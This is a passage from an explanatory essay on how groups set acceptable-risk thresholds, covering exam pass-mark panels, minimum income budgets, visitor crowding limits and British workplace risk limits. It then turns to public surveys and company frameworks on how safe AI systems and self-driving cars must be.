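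Kim and colleagues tested the procedure in computer experiments without human users. It identified feasible rules efficiently, but the experiments cannot show how a manager would respond to the results. The proof of accuracy covers only thresholds on the first list. The experiments found no failures for thresholds added later, but Kim and colleagues recommend that users who want guaranteed accuracy enter every possible threshold at the start.

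That is good statistical advice, but it may influence the user's judgement. A list that runs up to 20% can make 20% seem like a reasonable risk, and the manager may accept a rule that passes at that level because it is the only one available. The students in Berninghaus and colleagues' market experiment mostly lowered their aspirations when a plan fell short. Before she sees any results, the manager could write down the highest risk she would accept for each problem and for both together. The program could still test looser thresholds, but she would have to give a reason for adopting one.

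### Where the search starts

The first outcome that an interactive method shows people may act as an anchor. *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (Buchanan and Corner, 1997) compared two ways of searching for a solution to a problem with three objectives. In one, people searched freely. In the other, the Zionts–Wallenius method, people judged proposed trade-offs, and their answers determined what they were shown next. The starting point influenced people's final choice with the Zionts–Wallenius method but had no significant effect in the free search.

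Buchanan and Corner suggest that the structure of a method affects how strongly it anchors people. That makes sense, because someone searching freely can jump to a very different outcome, whereas someone answering one trade-off question after another may stay close to where they began. But an effect may exist even if it isn't statistically significant, and comparing two methods can't show which of their differences mattered.

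If the explanation is right, Wierzbicki's procedure should anchor people less than Chen and colleagues', because it lets users replace all their desired levels at once instead of moving one bound per round. Both procedures still have starting points, since Wierzbicki's users first see the best possible level of each objective and the other program's users begin with their own bounds. A designer could let people jump to any part of the feasible range and have them search twice, from starting points that are far apart. If the baker's first search ends at 250 customers and €600 and her second at 300 customers and €500, the designer can show her both results and ask whether she would be content with either. If she would, her thresholds should include both.

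## Panels and publics that set standards

The baker can be content with either of two results because the bakery is hers. A dental school needs a single pass mark for all its students, and often gets one by asking a panel of teachers. Other bodies ask groups of citizens what income a household needs, or ask hikers how many people are too many at a viewpoint. Britain's safety regulator has published limits on the risk of death a workplace may pose. All of them must settle on one standard, although the people they consult disagree. Some have repeated the exercise with different people, so we can see whether the answer stays the same.

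### Pass marks

The Angoff method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, is one of the most widely used ways to set a pass mark. The judges, usually people who teach or practise the subject, work out the mark by imagining a borderline candidate, one who is only just good enough.

1. The judges agree on a description of the borderline candidate.
2. For each question, each judge estimates the share of borderline candidates who would answer correctly.
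3. Each judge's estimates add up to the number of questions that judge expects a borderline candidate to get right.
4. The average of these totals is the pass mark.

The table shows made-up estimates for a test with four questions.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Expected correct answers | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

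The average is 2.6 out of 4, or 65%, so a candidate needs three correct answers. On a longer test, about half of the borderline candidates, whom the judges consider just good enough, would score below the pass mark and fail. An exam board that wants to pass most of them has to choose a lower mark.

*Angoff anchor statements* points out that judges may also have different candidates in mind and can read words such as "would" and "should" differently. A judge who estimates what a borderline dentist should know is answering a different question from one who estimates what that dentist would get right. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 questions before rating them, and the judges expected less of candidates on the questions they had got wrong. Those questions may have been harder, but a panel could also be setting a low standard where its own knowledge is weak.

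### Two panels, one exam

*Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* (Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Malaysia that split 12 dental teachers into two panels with similar experience, rank and specialities. Both panels had the same training and rated the same final-year exam paper. Each teacher rated every question three times and saw a summary of the ratings between rounds. Before the last round, the panels discussed their disagreements.

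For the 20 multiple-choice questions, one panel set an average pass mark of 49% and the other 66%. A student would need 10 correct answers to pass by the first panel's standard and 14 by the second's. Judges within each panel largely agreed, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.9 points. If all the judges had set their marks independently, chance would seldom have put the panels' averages more than three points apart.

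Ho and colleagues can't say what caused the gap. The panels had different moderators, and the second panel's teachers had somewhat more experience. The first panel's mark was also close to the 50% that the faculty normally uses, so its judges may have been reproducing a familiar number. The gap was smaller for the ten short-answer questions (52% against 57%) and could be due to chance.

Swedish panels did much better with a simpler procedure. *Consistency between inter-institutional panels* (Dalum, Paulsson and colleagues, 2024) compared how teachers at two universities rated 267 questions from three exams for dentists trained outside the European Union. The teachers answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether a minimally qualified dentist would get each question right, and a "maybe" counted as 0.3 of a correct answer. They had no training and never met to discuss their ratings. The pass marks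 were 73% to 75% at one university and 72% to 74% at the other, and the two panels' ratings of individual questions correlated at 0.88.

Earlier studies differ on whether separate panels set similar pass marks. Ho and colleagues describe several in which the marks were nearly the same, including a comparison of nine American licensing tests for teachers, but judges in some of those studies knew how hard candidates had found each question. In *Standard setting in Australian medical schools*, nine schools used various methods to set pass marks for the same questions. Four set the mark at 50%, one at 55% and four at 60%, so a student who scored 57% would have passed at five schools and failed at the other four.

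Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, compared three panels in each of six exercises. In four of the six, differences between panels made up a large part of the total error. They conclude that the spread of opinion within one panel gives only a lower bound on how much the result would change if someone repeated the exercise. The reason is easiest to see in a formula. If *m* separate panels have *n* judges each, the variance of the average pass mark is

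σ²<sub>panel</sub> / *m* + σ²<sub>judge</sub> / (*mn*),

where σ<sub>panel</sub> measures how much whole panels differ and σ<sub>judge</sub> how much judges differ within a panel. Suppose these are 5 and 6 points. With nine judges in one panel, the standard error of the pass mark is 5.4 points, although anyone who looks only at the spread within the panel will estimate it at 2. The same nine judges in three panels of three would bring it down to 3.5. For anyone collecting thresholds for an AI system, a few small groups that never speak to each other may therefore be worth more than one large group. Very small groups may differ more from one another, though, which would reduce the gain.

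### Rounds of feedback

Many exam boards use a modified version of the method in which judges see each other's ratings and then rate again. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* followed a panel for the Korean medical licensing exam through five rounds. The judges' opinions converged, and the pass mark fell from 217 of 320 questions (67.8%) after the first round to 198 (61.9%) after the fifth. The last two rounds made little difference.

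The panel also tried the Hofstee method, in which judges name the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept. Its first answers were 61.4% and 70.4% for the pass mark, and 3.4% and 11.3% for the failure rate. Combined with the candidates' actual scores, these limits gave a pass mark of 65.0%, which would fail 7.9% of candidates. Judges using this method consider the consequences of a standard as well as its level, so it can prevent a pass mark that would fail half the candidates. However, a strong or weak group of candidates can shift the standard.

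*Insights into the Angoff method* cites research in which discussion brought judges' estimates closer to each other but no closer to the share of candidates who answered correctly. Showing judges how candidates performed does change their estimates, but perhaps too easily. In *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) gave judges performance data, some of which were false. Ho and colleagues report that the judges changed their ratings substantially even in response to the false data. A panel that sees an AI developer's forecast before setting a limit could defer to it in the same way.

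### What a household needs

Since 2008, researchers at Loughborough University have asked groups of the British public to agree on what households need for an acceptable standard of living. They call the cost of meeting those needs the Minimum Income Standard. It is used to help calculate the "living wage" that some employers choose to pay.

The Dutch surveys on making ends meet asked each person for a total income, whereas the British groups build up the total item by item. Robert Walker, who made the case for this kind of group discussion in the 1980s, objected that surveys demand immediate answers to complex questions that few people have thought about. He also worried that people would repeat what they believed experts ought to hear. Fahmy, Sutton and Pemberton (2015) note in *Are We All Agreed?* that critics have long questioned whether surveys on the necessities of life find a real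 consensus.

The procedure has five main steps.

1. A group of about six to eight people meets. They all live in the type of household under discussion but have different incomes and backgrounds. They consider a made-up household instead of their own.
2. They imagine walking through its home room by room and list what it needs, including the quality of each item, how long it should last and where to buy it. Then they turn to needs outside the home.
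3. A nutritionist checks the food, and another expert works out the fuel needed for heating. The researchers take any changes to the food back to the public.
4. New groups in other places check the list and try to settle anything the earlier groups could not.
5. The researchers price everything on it.

*The minimum income standard as a benchmark of a 'participatory social minimum'* (Davis, Hirsch and Padley) describes how groups deal with disagreement. Parents differed over whether a tumble dryer is a luxury, then agreed that a family with three or more children needs one. One group could not decide whether a minimum should cover school trips abroad. The researchers put both sides' arguments to a later group, which decided that trips within the UK were enough. The groups don't vote or need unanimous agreement, so the facilitators have some influence over when a question counts as settled.

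New groups draw up the list from scratch every four years and review it halfway through. Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) covers the latest review, by 13 groups of seven to nine people. To change an item, a group had to give a clear reason and reach a consensus. Otherwise the item stayed and the researchers updated its price. This rule protects the standard from one group's whims, but a poor decision can remain until the list is next redone from scratch.

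### How steady the standard is

Davis and colleagues compared the budgets that different groups drew up for a single person in 2008 and 2014. After inflation, the total had fallen by only 2.5%, even though the second set of groups started from scratch. For most families with children, the change between 2008 and 2016 ranged from a 4% fall to a 3% rise. The budget for a lone parent with a baby rose 12%, largely because groups decided in 2012 that families with children need a car, citing worse public transport.

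Some changes had no such explanation. Parents listed six glass tumblers in 2012 and eight in 2016. Spending on toiletries rose when the facilitators had groups list each item instead of guessing a total, so the form of the question still matters even when people have hours to discuss it. Davis and colleagues advise against reading much into small changes.

The record is impressive, but two panels working at the same time would be a stronger test, because real needs may have changed between 2008 and 2014 and hidden differences between the groups. The same research team also ran the exercise each time, with the same definition of a minimum and the same imaginary walk through the home. Another team with another definition might get equally steady results at a different level.

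In the 2026 review, groups changed the standard by basing every budget on private renting. They still thought that social housing, which public bodies and charities let at low rents, was good enough for pensioners and families, but they no longer believed that a household could get it within a reasonable time. A single pensioner now needs £21,300 a year before tax, compared with £15,900 in social housing. A system that stored only the £21,300 figure would overestimate the income needed by a pensioner who already has a social tenancy. It should store the list of needs and work out the cost for each household.

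### How many people at a viewpoint

Since 1978, American law has required plans for national parks to include limits on visitor numbers. More visitors generally cause more damage and crowding, but the main difficulty, according to *How much is too much* (Manning, 2002), is deciding how much of either to accept. One common way to decide is to ask visitors.

At Delicate Arch in Utah, researchers in 1993 showed 473 visitors a series of 16 photographs of the arch with different numbers of people around it. The visitors rated how acceptable each scene was. Researchers average such ratings, plot them against the number of people, and look for the point where the curve crosses from acceptable to unacceptable. Suppose that on a scale from −4 to +4 the average rating is +0.6 for 30 people and −0.9 for 40. A straight line between these points crosses zero at

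30 + 10 × 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 34 people.

Asking people to judge photographs has an advantage over asking how crowded they felt. Vaske and Shelby (2008) point out that a feeling of crowding combines the number of people someone met with a judgement about that number. The photographs fix the number, so the answer reflects only the judgement.

The crossing point alone doesn't show how much visitors disagree. The average rating for 34 people is zero if every visitor rates the scene at zero, but also if half rate it +4 and the other half −4, in which case a limit of 34 leaves half the visitors very unhappy with what it allows. Heywood explains that researchers speak of a "social norm" only when individual ratings show shared agreement, which they usually measure by the spread of the ratings, such as the standard deviation. The visitors to Delicate Arch agreed to a considerable extent, which makes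 their average more useful. Even so, when ratings are spread evenly around the average, about half of visitors will find the scene at the crossing point unacceptable, so a park that wants to satisfy most people has to choose a lower number.

Parks that adopt such limits often allow exceptions. PEER (2016) reports that the limit on one Alcatraz Island road is 43 people per view for 90% of the time. The standard sets no limit for the other 10%, when 50 people and 500 are equally acceptable. An agency can also have a workable way to find a threshold without adopting one. PEER, a group that campaigns on behalf of public employees and wants parks to use limits more, found that only seven of 108 major parks and similar areas had set any limits, mostly for particular sites.

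### Getting used to the crowd

Visitors to Delicate Arch generally rated the crowds they had met in line with the curve from the photographs. This is good evidence that their ratings were consistent, but it doesn't show what shaped them. People who visit a busy place may have grown used to crowds, and those who hate crowds may have stopped coming before anyone could survey them.

The second possibility can loosen a standard even if nobody changes their mind. In an extreme invented case, the regular visitors' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100 people. After each survey, the park allows the median number, and everyone with a lower limit stops coming. The median is 50 in the first survey, 75 in the second and about 88 in the third. To avoid this, a park would have to survey former visitors as well as current ones. The same applies to a company that asks only its current users how many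 errors they would accept from an AI product.

Standards can also shape visitors' expectations. National Parks Traveler's *Crowding In National Parks May Not Always Be Bad, Says Study* (2026) reports on researchers who argue that park policies and visitor standards helped cement the expectation of solitude. They add that other people can make a place feel safer and livelier. If so, ratings may rise with the first few visitors before they fall, and an acceptable crowd has a lower limit as well as an upper one. A method that looks for a single crossing point would miss the lower limit.

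None of this proves that most visitors' answers simply follow what they are used to. Researchers could test this by surveying the same people, including those who stop visiting, before and after a park changes its numbers.

### Tolerable risk at work

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, uses two limits on a person's annual risk of death, with a zone between them. The approach grew out of a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. The inquiry's 1987 report recommended that the regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so in 1988, revised its document in 1992, and issued guidance for all industries in 2001. The table shows the limits.

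| Zone | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Normally unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if the employer reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 adds up to nearly 4% over a 40-year working life. Most British workplaces are far safer than that, so the middle zone matters more in practice. In that zone, an employer must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that dates from a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

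Suppose 200 workers each face a 1 in 5,000 risk of dying each year, and a new guard on a machine would halve it. The guard would prevent 0.02 deaths a year, or one every 50 years. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000 a year. The employer would probably have to fit a guard that costs £60,000 a year but not one that costs £2 million. The regulator has no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so someone has to judge the cases in between.

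The regulator distinguishes between tolerating a risk and accepting it. People who tolerate a risk put up with it for some benefit and expect someone to keep reducing it. This resembles the difference between the least a person would take and what would satisfy them. It also addresses a weakness of single thresholds, because an employer just inside the upper limit must still reduce the risk. A designer could easily give an AI system the two outer limits. The middle zone is harder, because the system would need an exchange rate between lives and money, and bounded objectives are partly meant to avoid such trade-offs.

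A limit on each person's risk also doesn't cover how many people might die at once. The 2001 guidance therefore includes a separate limit for major accidents, under which the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000.

The public had much less say in these numbers than in the Minimum Income Standard. Officials based the upper limit for workers largely on the risks in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, and made the limit for the public ten times stricter. They invited comments on drafts, but people who reply to such consultations choose to take part and often have an interest in the outcome. The regulator didn't ask a representative sample to name limits, so there is no measure of agreement to compare with those for exams and parks. The limits have lasted for decades, and firms can work with them. But a limit based on the risks that miners and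 fishermen already ran may reflect a shortage of other jobs more than the level of risk they found tolerable.

### What discussion changes

Discussion does seem to bring a group's judgments closer together. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, a Korean panel rated two practice exams for nurses. In their first ratings of each exam, the judges disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points, on 36 questions in the first exam but only three in the second. They had apparently carried over a shared idea of the borderline nurse, although practice at rating and differences between the exams may also have reduced the disagreement.

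Agreement within a group is still a poor guide to what another group would decide. The Malaysian panels set very different standards after discussion, while the Swedish panels set nearly the same ones without any. The Swedish panels were also larger and gave simpler ratings, so this comparison doesn't show that discussion drives panels apart. But the gap between the Malaysian panels is consistent with the auction for unpleasant noises, where bids converged within groups but not between groups with different starting numbers.

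It is harder to measure whether people understand the question better afterwards. The British groups often produce reasons that a survey would miss. For instance, when they discussed whether a home needs internet access, parents of small children explained how hard it is to use a library computer with a toddler. A designer who receives the reason along with the threshold can tell when the threshold no longer applies. However, a change of mind does not by itself show better understanding, since the judges who adjusted their ratings to false data also had what looked like new information.

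A confident speaker can lead a group to a number that most members would not have chosen. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully remove this risk. They have two researchers analyse each discussion together, and they write decisions on a flipchart so that anyone can object. Their use of later groups may be the better protection, because a new group hears an argument from a facilitator instead of the person who first made it, and a good argument should still persuade them.

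Exam panels can check for undue influence more directly because they record ratings before and after discussion. If five judges start at 40, 50, 50, 60 and 80 and all finish near 80, one person has moved the group. That judge may have noticed something the others missed, and a second panel that hears the same point could help settle whether that happened. A designer should therefore collect private answers, allow discussion, and then collect private answers again.

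The choice of panel members can affect a threshold as much as their discussion does. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* describes how researchers, clinicians and people with spinal injuries agreed that extra training would be worthwhile if it added 6 points on a 100-point scale of strength. When the researchers later questioned people who had done the training and therapists who had delivered it, the people with injuries wanted at least 3 points and the therapists wanted 9. The paper treats the fact that 6 lies between these figures as support for the threshold, but a gain of 4 points would have fallen short of it despite exceeding the minimum that the people with injuries wanted. The training had no effect on strength, so it would have failed to meet any of the three thresholds.

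### Testing a standard against results

Even if all panels chose the same pass mark, it could be wrong. The Swedish panels agreed with each other much more closely than with the candidates' results, with which their judgments correlated at 0.49 and 0.45. Even perfect predictions of those results would show only that the judges knew which questions were hard. The exam is meant to keep unsafe dentists from practising, and testing whether it does would require studying how dentists perform at work. A licensing body can't see what harm the candidates who failed would have done, because they don't practise, but it could compare dentists who barely passed with those who passed easily. If the first group's patients fare no worse, the mark may be stricter than necessary.

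A similar check is possible for the Minimum Income Standard. According to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, people below the standard are unlikely to have an acceptable standard of living, but people above it aren't guaranteed one, because some have extra needs, for example because of a disability. Interviews with households just above and just below the standard could show how often it misclassifies them.

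Limits on rare disasters are much harder to test. If 100 people live beside a factory and each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the factory will kill one of them about once a century. Nobody can tell from a few years without a death whether the factory meets the limit, let alone whether the neighbours would still accept the limit after a death.

For everyday outcomes, the designer of an AI system is better placed to check a threshold than an exam board is, because the system can record outcomes on both sides of it during a trial. The designer could pick outcomes that fell just inside and just outside the threshold and ask the affected people whether each was acceptable, without telling them which side it fell on. If they reject many of the outcomes just inside the threshold, the designer should tighten it, even if the panel firmly agreed on it.

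## What people say they would accept from AI

Some researchers have asked the public directly how safe AI would have to be. Most of these surveys concern either a worldwide catastrophe or a fatal crash in a self-driving car. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a survey of 933 Australians, the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025, with these results:

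- 94% expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation.
- 80% would support a ten-year delay in developing advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

### Safe as a plane, or one chance in a hundred

The aviation answer implies an extremely strict limit, since a passenger's risk of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. The last answer suggests a much looser one. If everyone who didn't refuse the 1% risk of catastrophe would accept it, at least 44% of the sample both expected AI to be as safe as flying and would accept that risk.

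These people's answers may be consistent. In Noetel's paraphrase, the aviation question mentions no benefit, while the trade-off question offers two enormous ones. People may accept more risk for a larger benefit, as a patient might with surgery. The word "expect" also prompts people to describe what would satisfy them, whereas the trade-off question asks what they would tolerate.

Another explanation is that few respondents know how safe flying is. Someone can say that AI should be as safe as a plane without having 1 in 30 million, or any other number, in mind. The 94% figure is good evidence that people want AI to be very safe, but a designer shouldn't turn it into a numerical limit without asking respondents a further question.

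The trade-off is closer to a usual threshold question, but it tests only one percentage. People who refused 1% might accept 0.9% or nothing at all, and those who didn't refuse might accept as much as 10%. The threshold technique would have continued with other percentages to find each person's limit.

The answers to the question about delay show that most people would wait ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay, though many of them would not live to see it end. These answers don't yield a threshold for acceptable risk, because someone who finds both 5% and 0.5% intolerable still has a reason to prefer 0.5%, and so does someone who would tolerate either.

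In other surveys, people have set conditions without giving numbers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey in which a majority thought that developers should never build expert-level AI, or should build it only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. Just under one in ten wanted normal commercial development or the fastest possible progress. 30% said that developers should never build superhuman AI. These respondents have no risk limit to give, like the patients who refuse an operation that always works.

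The answer options also affect the results. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,010 Australians, who preferred balanced rules for AI. When the researchers removed that option, 69% chose strict rules. SARA's question about government was also a forced choice, and 74% of respondents worried more about too little regulation than too much. Such a question shows which way people lean but not how far, because someone who is nearly content with the current rules can give the same answer as someone who wants a ban.

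### Checking the "4,000 times" claim

Noetel's headline claim is that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher than the aviation standard Australians expect. The evidence combines a risk per flight, a number of deaths per year and a forecast to 2100. Expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. Dividing 2% by the flight risk of 1 in 30 million gives a ratio of 600,000, which means little because the forecast covers about 75 years and the flight risk covers a single flight.

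Noetel's article doesn't show how it got the 4,000, but the calculation probably compares deaths per year. The article likens the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With 330 people on each plane, that would kill about 600,000 people a year, which is 4,000 times the 150 or so who die on commercial flights. Over 75 years, that comes to 45 million deaths. A 2% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 2.25 billion people has the same average toll. The table shows how the multiple changes with the size of the catastrophe.

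| Deaths in the catastrophe | Average deaths a year, at a 2% chance by 2100 | Multiple of aviation deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 213,000 | 1,400 |
| 2.25 billion | 600,000 | 4,000 |
| 8 billion | 2.1 million | 14,000 |

So 4,000 is a reasonable figure within a wide range, and even the lowest multiple in the table leaves a very large gap. But Noetel also writes that Australians currently face this level of risk, which doesn't follow, because the forecast covers the rest of the century and most of the risk may come from systems nobody has built yet. Aviation also kills some people in most years, while a 2% chance of catastrophe will most likely kill nobody. People may care about that difference, which the average doesn't show.

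The forecast is the weakest part of the comparison. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the same institute in which the wording of a question changed people's estimates of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Forecasters with a good record in prediction tournaments, like those Noetel cites, may be much less affected by wording. But if their 2% were too high by a factor of 7,500, a hundredth of the effect in that survey, the gap with aviation would disappear.

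The calculation is more useful in reverse, because it converts "as safe as flying" into a limit on the chance of catastrophe. Dividing 2% by 4,000 gives a limit of 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000, by 2100. That is 2,000 times stricter than the 1% that up to half of the same respondents might accept.

Anyone who promises aviation-level safety has to decide whether to match aviation's risk per flight or its total deaths per year. Respondents who asked for the safety of a plane could have meant either. Suppose a billion people each use an AI assistant once a day, and each use carries a 1 in 30 million risk of death. About 12,000 people would die every year. To hold the total to 150, as in aviation, the risk per use would have to be about 1 in 2.4 billion.

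Other industries also don't agree on a standard that AI could borrow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The loosest is far stricter than a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2100, which averages about 1 in 7,500 a year, and such a catastrophe would presumably kill many more people. The paper also notes that AI's benefits may not be comparable to any other industry's. That could justify a looser limit, but only if the people at risk agree that the benefits are worth it.

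### How much safer than a human driver

Self-driving cars are an easier subject for a survey, because people know what driving is like and governments record how many people it kills. When researchers began asking the public how safe these cars should be, existing proposals ranged from as safe as a human driver to a hundred times safer. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) tried to replace such guesses with a measurement by surveying 499 people, all from the city of Tianjin according to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018).

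1. Respondents consider a level of traffic risk, either for cars with human drivers or for self-driving ones. The researchers state the risk as deaths per kilometre driven or deaths per head of population.
2. Respondents say whether they would never accept it, find it hard to accept, find it easy to accept or fully accept it.
3. For each kind of car, the researchers fit a curve that relates the share of people who accept a risk to the logarithm of that risk.
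4. They compare the risks at which the two kinds of car are equally acceptable.

People wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers before accepting them at the same rate. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of people accept human drivers at 16 deaths per 100,000, but self-driving cars reach 60% acceptance only at 4 per 100,000, then self-driving cars have to be four times as safe. The security association ASIS applied the four-to-five-times ratio to an estimated global rate of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 and got an acceptable rate of about three to five.

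This method avoids asking people how many times safer a car should be, a question that tends to produce round numbers. But the result shows how differently people treat the two kinds of car, not whether they find either acceptable. The ratio could still be four if it compared the risks that only 20% of people accepted for each kind of car, even though 80% rejected both. A limit also depends on whether "hard to accept" counts as acceptance. Liu, interviewed in *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, called the results "not conclusive" and wanted to repeat the survey in more countries.

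It also matters here whether risk is measured per kilometre or per person. Suppose self-driving cars are four times as safe per kilometre, but people travel twice as far because they can work or sleep on the way. Deaths per person would then only halve, from 17.4 to 8.7 per 100,000, which is well above the acceptable rate.

Part of the demand for extra safety may come from drivers who think they are already safer than average, and so would not be impressed by a car that is only safer than the average driver. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) describes a study by Nees in which most people rated their own driving as above average.

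A respondent who thinks she is a safer driver than average may be right. If nine drivers in ten have one crash per million kilometres and the tenth has eleven, the average is two, so nine in ten are safer than average. A car that only matched the average would double those nine drivers' risk, and a car four times as safe as the average would be only twice as safe as they are. A designer who asks people how much safer a system should be therefore has to specify whether the comparison is with the average driver, a sober and attentive driver, or the respondent.

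The 2026 paper also cites a study by Hulse and others in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Pedestrians don't have to give up control of a car, and other people's driving endangers them. A safety threshold based only on car buyers' answers could keep off the road a system that pedestrians and cyclists would welcome.

Trust also seems to affect these judgements. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by how they saw the risks of AI. The more worried groups also saw worse hazards on the road. But when people compared AI with human drivers, their answers were related to how much they trusted AI, not how worried they were.

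If people set strict thresholds partly out of distrust, outside checks may relax those thresholds more than better crash statistics would. Only 23% of the Australians surveyed in SARA trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, while nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. A person's threshold may depend on who checks the AI, so a designer should record both.

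Experience may also change the threshold. The polling firm Public First (2025) found that in most groups of respondents, a majority thought they were unlikely to ride in a self-driving car, mainly because they considered it more dangerous. The gap in perceived danger was much smaller in areas that already had such cars. Familiarity may have reassured people there, but companies may also have chosen to launch where people were already less worried.

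The approach used for cars could extend to errors in medicine or public services, but a single acceptable error rate would be misleading there. Suppose an AI system checks 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. If it approves every claim, it misses all the frauds but has an error rate of only 1%. A system that catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly accuses 90 honest claimants has the same error rate. Someone who had agreed to 1% might object strongly to either. It would be better to show people which combinations of missed frauds and false accusations the system can achieve, then ask them for a separate limit on each.

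### Who sets the limits now

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems largely write their own limits on catastrophic risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

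Under these criteria, a policy should state a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk the developer will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. The criteria also cover whether the developer consulted the public or regulators about it. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a condition an outsider could measure.

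A developer that states no risk tolerance still has one in practice, because each time it releases a system it accepts whatever risk remains after its precautions. But outsiders can't examine that choice, and they can't easily notice if the developer accepts more risk the next time. Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors. If each one allowed itself 10% more risk than the riskiest rival's last system, five rounds would raise the risk by 61%, even if no developer changed its written policy.

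The scores measure what companies commit to in their documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria partly from aviation and nuclear power, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, a developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall. Of the four areas assessed, it would score lowest on analysing and evaluating risk (39%), which includes setting a tolerance, so developers can't improve their practice on tolerances just by copying competitors.

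The law may also discourage companies from setting precise limits. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own policies, and a limit such as "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths" is much easier for a regulator to enforce than a promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk.

Experts outside the companies have tried to work out what better thresholds would look like. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) drew on a meeting in Berkeley in November 2024 and an online workshop a month later. Participants came from universities, industry, civil society and government. The paper advises developers to leave a margin of safety, to compare a system's risks with a suitable case without the system, and to set thresholds through discussion among several kinds of stakeholder. It recommends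 "good, not perfect" thresholds over waiting for better data, but leaves others to decide the final red lines.

The paper's first draft dealt with malicious uses of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. In response to the workshop and other feedback, Raman and colleagues extended it to harms such as discrimination and economic disruption. The choice of participants can therefore determine which outcomes get a limit at all. Civil-society groups may well raise concerns that developers miss, but their representatives are not a sample of the people they speak for.

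### Experts or the public

The argument for letting experts set limits is strongest where a limit depends on technical facts. The public can't be expected to know which dangerous abilities a test would reveal, or how much a safeguard reduces the risk. They may name a limit that no system can meet, or one so strict that false alarms block useful systems. Their answers also depend on the question, as the contrast between aviation safety and the 1% trade-off suggests.

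But expertise helps much less with rare catastrophes. Noetel reports estimates from AI researchers and company leaders ranging from 2% to 25%. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for such events rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Engineers can draw on many earlier bridges when they set a limit for a new one, but nobody has comparable records for an AI catastrophe.

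Even if experts agreed on the risk, they would still have to decide which benefits justify taking it, and they differ from the public on this. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public to rate 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. The table shows both groups' average ratings for two of the statements. Negative figures mean people rated the risk or benefit as low.

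| What AI might do in ten years | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Benefit: experts | Benefit: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise, understand and empathise with emotions | −1.0% | 29.1% | 19.2% | −6.3% |
| Control what and how we learn | 25.5% | 37.6% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

Judging by their own values, experts might see little need to limit emotion-reading AI, while the public would probably want a strict limit. Experts may know that the technology is less dangerous than people fear. But the public also rated its benefit lower than experts did, and knowing the danger doesn't determine how much anyone should value a machine's empathy.

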